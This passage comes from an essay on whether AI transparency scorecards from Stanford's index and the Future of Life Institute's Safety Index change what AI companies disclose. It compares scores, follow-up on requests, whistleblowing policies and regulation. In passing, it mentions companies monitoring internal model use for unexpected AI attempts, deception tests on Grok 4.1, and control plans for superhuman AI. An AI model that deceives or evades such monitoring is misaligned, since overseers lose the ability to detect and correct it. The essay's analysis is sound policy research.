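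The result also looks better than it was because some companies refused to take part. Cohere and Inflection both scored below average in 2023 and did not take part in 2024, so the researchers had no new scores for them and couldn't count them as companies that failed to improve.

Little of the new information was about risk. According to Wan and colleagues, most of it covered the use of human labor to create training data, the computing power used in training, and the policies that govern users. Bommasani's team saw very little progress in how much developers disclose about whether their safeguards work.

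### The fall to 41

The average fell to 40.69 in the December 2025 edition, and Wan and colleagues concluded that the earlier progress had deteriorated. The average exaggerates the decline, because the index was no longer scoring the same companies. These are the nine that it scored in both years:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
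| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| **Average of the companies listed** | **36** | **55** | **49** |

These nine developers lost about 6 points on average, while the average for the whole index fell by 17. Most of the overall fall came from companies joining and leaving the index. xAI and Midjourney entered with 14 points each, and the group behind StarCoder, which had scored 85, was no longer included.

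Only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged, so even the 6 points aren't a fair measure of lost openness. A company could have published the same kinds of information as before and scored lower.

Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training its Jurassic-2 model took 6 × 10²³ calculations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it estimated the carbon emissions. In 2025, it gave no such figures for its newer model, Jamba 1.6.

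Meta's 29-point loss is also hard to attribute to the new indicators. Amazon and Google were graded on the same indicators and, like Meta, wrote their own reports in both years, but they lost only 2 and 6 points.

Companies were also less willing to take part. Seven of the 23 companies the team contacted in 2025 wrote a report, down from 14 of 19 the year before. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the team to compile them in 2025, and Microsoft, which also took part in 2024, declined. If the main benefit of the index comes from companies filling in its questionnaire, this drop is more worrying than the lower average.

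### Answers to the AI Safety Index's survey

Developers have also disclosed information in the Future of Life Institute's survey that wasn't public before, some of it about model misbehavior. The institute found no public plan from Z.ai for monitoring its models when employees use them. But Z.ai said in the survey that it logs all internal inputs and outputs of its models, keeps the logs for at least 30 days, and checks them for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by the AI. Nobody has verified this, but outsiders now have a specific claim to question.

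Companies still control what they reveal. On its survey form, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked them not to include anything confidential.

Five companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai. Cumming called this a win for transparency and said five leading companies had participated "for the first time". That can't mean all five were new, since OpenAI had taken part in July 2025 and xAI had answered for every earlier edition.

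The number of companies answering the survey stayed at five in 2026, but Meta replaced xAI, which Axios listed among the four that did not respond. In December the Future of Life Institute had suggested that Meta complete the survey, take part in voluntary international standards efforts, sign the EU's Code of Practice, and put more information in its model cards. By July Meta had answered the survey and reported more tests, but it had not submitted a report to the G7's Hiroshima process or signed the Code. Its grade for information sharing rose from a D- to a D+.

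Meta's survey response is one of the better candidates for a disclosure prompted by grading. It came after a poor grade and a specific request, and no law required it. But reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to AI risk changed after a leadership reshuffle, so the new managers might have been more open anyway. Five of Meta's competitors had already answered the previous survey.

xAI's silence may have a similar explanation. SpaceX confirmed in February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, about two months before the survey went out. Whatever the reason, the prospect of a lower grade didn't keep xAI in the survey.

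### What companies did after specific requests

A more systematic test is to compare what the institute asked companies to publish with what they published later. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), each of the seven companies got a list of improvements that would take "relatively modest effort". This table covers the requests for publication that went to several companies, and where they stood a year later in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026):

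| Request in July 2025 | Companies | Situation in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta | Anthropic had published a partial policy; the other three had not published theirs |
| Publish risk tests with new models | xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), DeepSeek | xAI and Meta had done so; Z.ai and DeepSeek had published almost nothing relevant |
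| Publish a safety framework, or strengthen a draft | xAI, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek | xAI had published a formal framework; the other two had none |
| Publish a plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | All seven | Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three best-graded companies |

Companies at least partly met four of these 18 requests. That is a poor result for changes that were supposed to be fairly easy, although a control plan is much more work than a whistleblowing policy.

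xAI accounts for two of the four. It had an F for risk assessment in July 2025, published its formal framework in August, and reported deception and other tests with Grok 4.1 in November. The timing fits an effect of grading, but xAI had already released a draft framework in February 2025 and had promised a framework at the Seoul summit. It had also faced criticism for releasing Grok 4 without a model card.

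### Whistleblowing policies

The partial success on whistleblowing shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a grade. A public policy matters for disclosure because employees may be the first to see a model misbehave, and outsiders can check whether the company protects those who speak up. The main events were:

- **October 2024:** OpenAI published its policy after a public row over agreements that restricted what staff could say. The first AI Safety Index had not yet come out.
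- **July 2025:** The institute asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to match OpenAI. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, launched a campaign with the same demand.
- **September 2025:** California's governor signed SB 53, which protects AI whistleblowers and which Anthropic had endorsed.
- **November 2025:** In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), a grading sheet, Anthropic still had no public policy but had said in the survey that it planned to share more soon.
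- **December 2025:** Anthropic published a policy on reporting violations of its safety framework.
- **January 2026:** OpenAI updated its policy.

Anthropic's policy came after the institute's request and covered a graded item. But it wasn't a response to a poor grade, since Anthropic had received an A- for governance in July, the highest of any company. The policy also fell short of the request. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that it doesn't cover all violations of law or other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not published.

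AIWI called Anthropic the first company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is generous, because California's new law, SB 53, requires an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. Anthropic was also preparing for regulation the same month. Its *Voluntary Commitments* says it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December.

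But a company can be required to set up a channel without being required to publish the policy behind it. The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed, comes closer to requiring publication. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), it mentions publishing the policy on a website as one way to make it available to workers. The law therefore better explains why Anthropic needed good procedures than why Anthropic made them public.

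The campaign is the more serious rival explanation, but it was connected to the index. The organizers' appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, cited the index as evidence that companies were keeping their policies private. It named Mistral, which the index didn't grade at the time. AIWI later helped the institute assess the quality of companies' policies. If Anthropic responded to the campaign, the index may deserve some credit, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much.

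OpenAI's update to its whistleblower policy suggests that competitors also influence what developers disclose. The Information reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the update followed similar steps by Anthropic and could put pressure on other companies. Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI were still the only two of the nine graded companies with a published whistleblower policy.

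One part of the index gives companies little reason to publish their policies. Its analysis of policy quality also counts companies' survey answers, so Google DeepMind scored 5.6 out of 10 without publishing its policy, while Anthropic scored 5.7 and OpenAI scored 5.4. Outsiders can read the survey answers, but they can't check them against the unpublished policy.

### Weaker pledges and better grades

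Four of the companies the institute grades have weakened their pledges to pause development. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The institute says that Google DeepMind effectively voided its earlier commitments and that Meta also weakened its pledge.

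Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in December 2025 to a B- in July 2026, although one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's grade rose from a D+ to a C-, OpenAI's stayed at a C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from a C+ to a C.

Reviewers gave reasons for the higher grades, praising Anthropic's definitions, thresholds and outside reviews, and Meta's account of how its models could cause harm. Not all the pledges changed between these two editions, so earlier grades may already have reflected some of the weakening. Still, a company looking only at the grades could conclude that it can weaken an important promise without lowering its grade, as long as it adds enough detail elsewhere.

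These four companies' retreat from their pause pledges shows that reputational pressure was too weak to keep them to those pledges once they feared that competitors would not pause too. It doesn't show that grading fails to increase openness, because a pause pledge is a commitment rather than a disclosure, and the companies told the public that they had changed their policies.

### Do large companies only avoid the bottom?

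Wan and colleagues suggest that major developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to lead. They base this on the five members of the Frontier Model Forum that they scored: Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. These companies ranked fourth to seventh and ninth of thirteen, so the researchers are nearly right that all five finished in the exact middle. DeepSeek came eighth, one point ahead of Meta.

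Amazon's history fits the idea. Its score was the lowest of the ten companies in 2023, at 12, then rose to 41 in 2024 and has hardly changed since. OpenAI, which started well above average, gained only one point in 2024, although it took part and could have gained 52.

However, these companies could have similar scores without paying attention to their rank. They all face copyright lawsuits or compete on computing power, which gives them the same reasons to keep the same things secret. Anthropic didn't write a report in 2025, which would be odd if it were worried about its rank. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI also let their ranks fall from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

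xAI is a clearer exception. It tied for last place in the transparency index, received an F in the 2026 AI Safety Index, and stopped answering the institute's survey. SpaceX's purchase valued it at about $250 billion, so it isn't too small to care about its reputation. If large companies do try to avoid the bottom, this seems to depend on who runs them and who their customers are.

### How a grade could change a company

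The best evidence that grading increases disclosure comes from direct contact between graders and companies. In 2024 the index team emailed companies and met with them online, and Wan and colleagues say that some companies set up internal processes for preparing their reports. In 2025 companies' corrections to their draft scores raised the average by almost ten points. Stein-Perlman, working alone, obtained two unpublished facts from an Anthropic employee.

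A different index also seems to have influenced companies. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study by Kogen (2022) of a 2018 ranking of 26 internet and telecommunications companies by their policies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the publisher's internal documents and interviewed people involved, including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the ranking's influence on companies was clear. Interviews can reveal motives that scores can't, although people may exaggerate the influence of a project they worked on. Nobody has done a comparable study of the AI scorecards.

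The press covers the grades, but much of the coverage is about things other than disclosure. Fortune (2025) singled out companies' D and F grades for existential safety, and Davies (2025), in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, led with the companies' lack of credible plans to prevent catastrophe. A company that wanted better headlines would gain more by publishing a plan for superintelligence than by improving its system cards.

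Bommasani's team hopes employees will use a low score to argue for more openness inside their company. AIWI appealed to employees directly, urging them to ask their leaders why the whistleblowing policy was still private. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that at least one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI's founder declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

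Customers probably put pressure on business suppliers such as IBM and Writer to disclose, because they want to know what they are buying. But these companies may have been open because their customers asked, rather than because they were being graded. IBM already scored 64 the first time it took part. Bommasani and colleagues also name investors as a possible source of pressure, which is plausible but still largely hypothetical for AI disclosure.

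Companies' public replies give little sign that grades change their plans. Google DeepMind told the Guardian in July 2025 that the assessments didn't take all of its safety work into account. When Reuters asked xAI about its December 2025 grade, it got what looked like an automated response, "Legacy media lies." Mistral objected in 2026 that the index was unfair to open-weight developers. None of these replies included a promise to publish anything. Anthropic gave a more useful answer in the survey about its whistleblowing policy, telling the institute what it was going to do.

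### Laws as a rival explanation

Disclosure laws arrived while the scorecards were expanding, so their effects on disclosure are easy to confuse. The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and California's SB 53 followed in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, though companies may prepare for it earlier.

The Future of Life Institute itself connects recent improvements to the law. It says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. All five are American or American-owned. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral also received poor grades for having no framework, and they still have none, which suggests that grades alone may not be enough to make developers publish one.

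This comparison is suggestive, but other factors may explain the difference. The five companies had all published some kind of framework before SB 53 became law, partly because of the promises they made in Seoul. However, Z.ai and Mistral made the same promises and didn't keep them. The five are also richer and have larger safety teams, which makes a framework easier to write.

System prompts offer a better test of whether grading increases disclosure, because the EU's Code only asks companies to give them to the regulator, not to publish them. Anthropic began publishing its prompts in August 2024, and xAI did so in May 2025, after unauthorized changes to its prompts had caused two scandals. Both started before the July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, which graded companies on this item, as did the two later editions. A year later, none of the other seven companies had started publishing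 their prompts.

Scorecards may have influenced some of the laws. Wan and colleagues say that the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill introduced in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act, both incorporated the first transparency index. If so, a disclosure that the law now requires could be an indirect result of grading.

The claim needs qualifying for Europe, because the European Parliament had already adopted a position in June 2023 that included transparency duties for foundation models, four months before the first edition of the index. The researchers could still have influenced the details.

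New laws also influence the scorecards, since both the institute and the Stanford team drew on them when preparing their latest editions. As laws and scorecards come to cover the same disclosures, it will become harder to tell whether a company is responding to a law or a scorecard.

The scorecards' publishers make no comparable claim of influence over California's law. The Future of Life Institute does campaign for regulation, but a successful campaign wouldn't show that its grades had worked.

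### Polluters and surgeons

Researchers in other fields have measured the effects of ratings more carefully. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel studied several hundred American companies, only some of which the rating agency KLD had assessed on their environmental record. KLD sold its ratings to investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. It had recently expanded its coverage, so the researchers could see what happened to companies rated for the first time.

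One study compared companies by their toxic emissions, which American law requires them to report to the government. Companies with poor ratings went on to improve more than companies with better ratings or none. The effect was mostly limited to companies in heavily regulated industries and those that could improve cheaply.

Low scorers also gained more in the transparency index between 2023 and 2024. Amazon and AI21 Labs had the lowest scores among the returning companies and gained 29 and 50 points, while Meta and OpenAI were near the top and gained 6 and 1. But low scorers have more easy points to gain, and the index had no ungraded companies for comparison. Chatterji and Toffel also measured emissions separately from the ratings, whereas the transparency index uses the same score to put pressure on companies and to measure their response. A company that gets better at filling in the form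 will therefore appear to have improved.

Their finding about regulation suggests that laws and scorecards could work together. A poor rating may matter more to a company that already has a regulator to worry about. This would be consistent with the fuller safety frameworks from American companies, but the law alone could also explain them.

The second study, *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003), offers a warning. It examined report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania, which began publishing the death rates of bypass patients for individual surgeons or hospitals in the early 1990s. The study used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare elderly patients in those states with patients elsewhere in the country.

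The researchers found that surgeons had started to avoid sicker patients. The average severity of illness among bypass patients, measured by hospital spending on them in the previous year, fell by roughly 4 to 5% relative to other states. More people had the operation, but the increase was mainly among healthier patients. Sicker patients had worse health outcomes, and the researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

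The states had tried to prevent this by adjusting the death rates for how ill each surgeon's patients were. But a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that don't appear in the records, and can turn away the patients most likely to worsen the surgeon's adjusted rate.

AI developers have a similar advantage over graders because they choose which tests to run and publish. In the 2024 transparency index, they also chose which flagship model would be scored, with guidance from the researchers. A company worried about its grade could drop a revealing test, as a surgeon might decline a difficult patient. The states could at least compare hospital records from before and after the report cards, but a test that a company never ran leaves no record.
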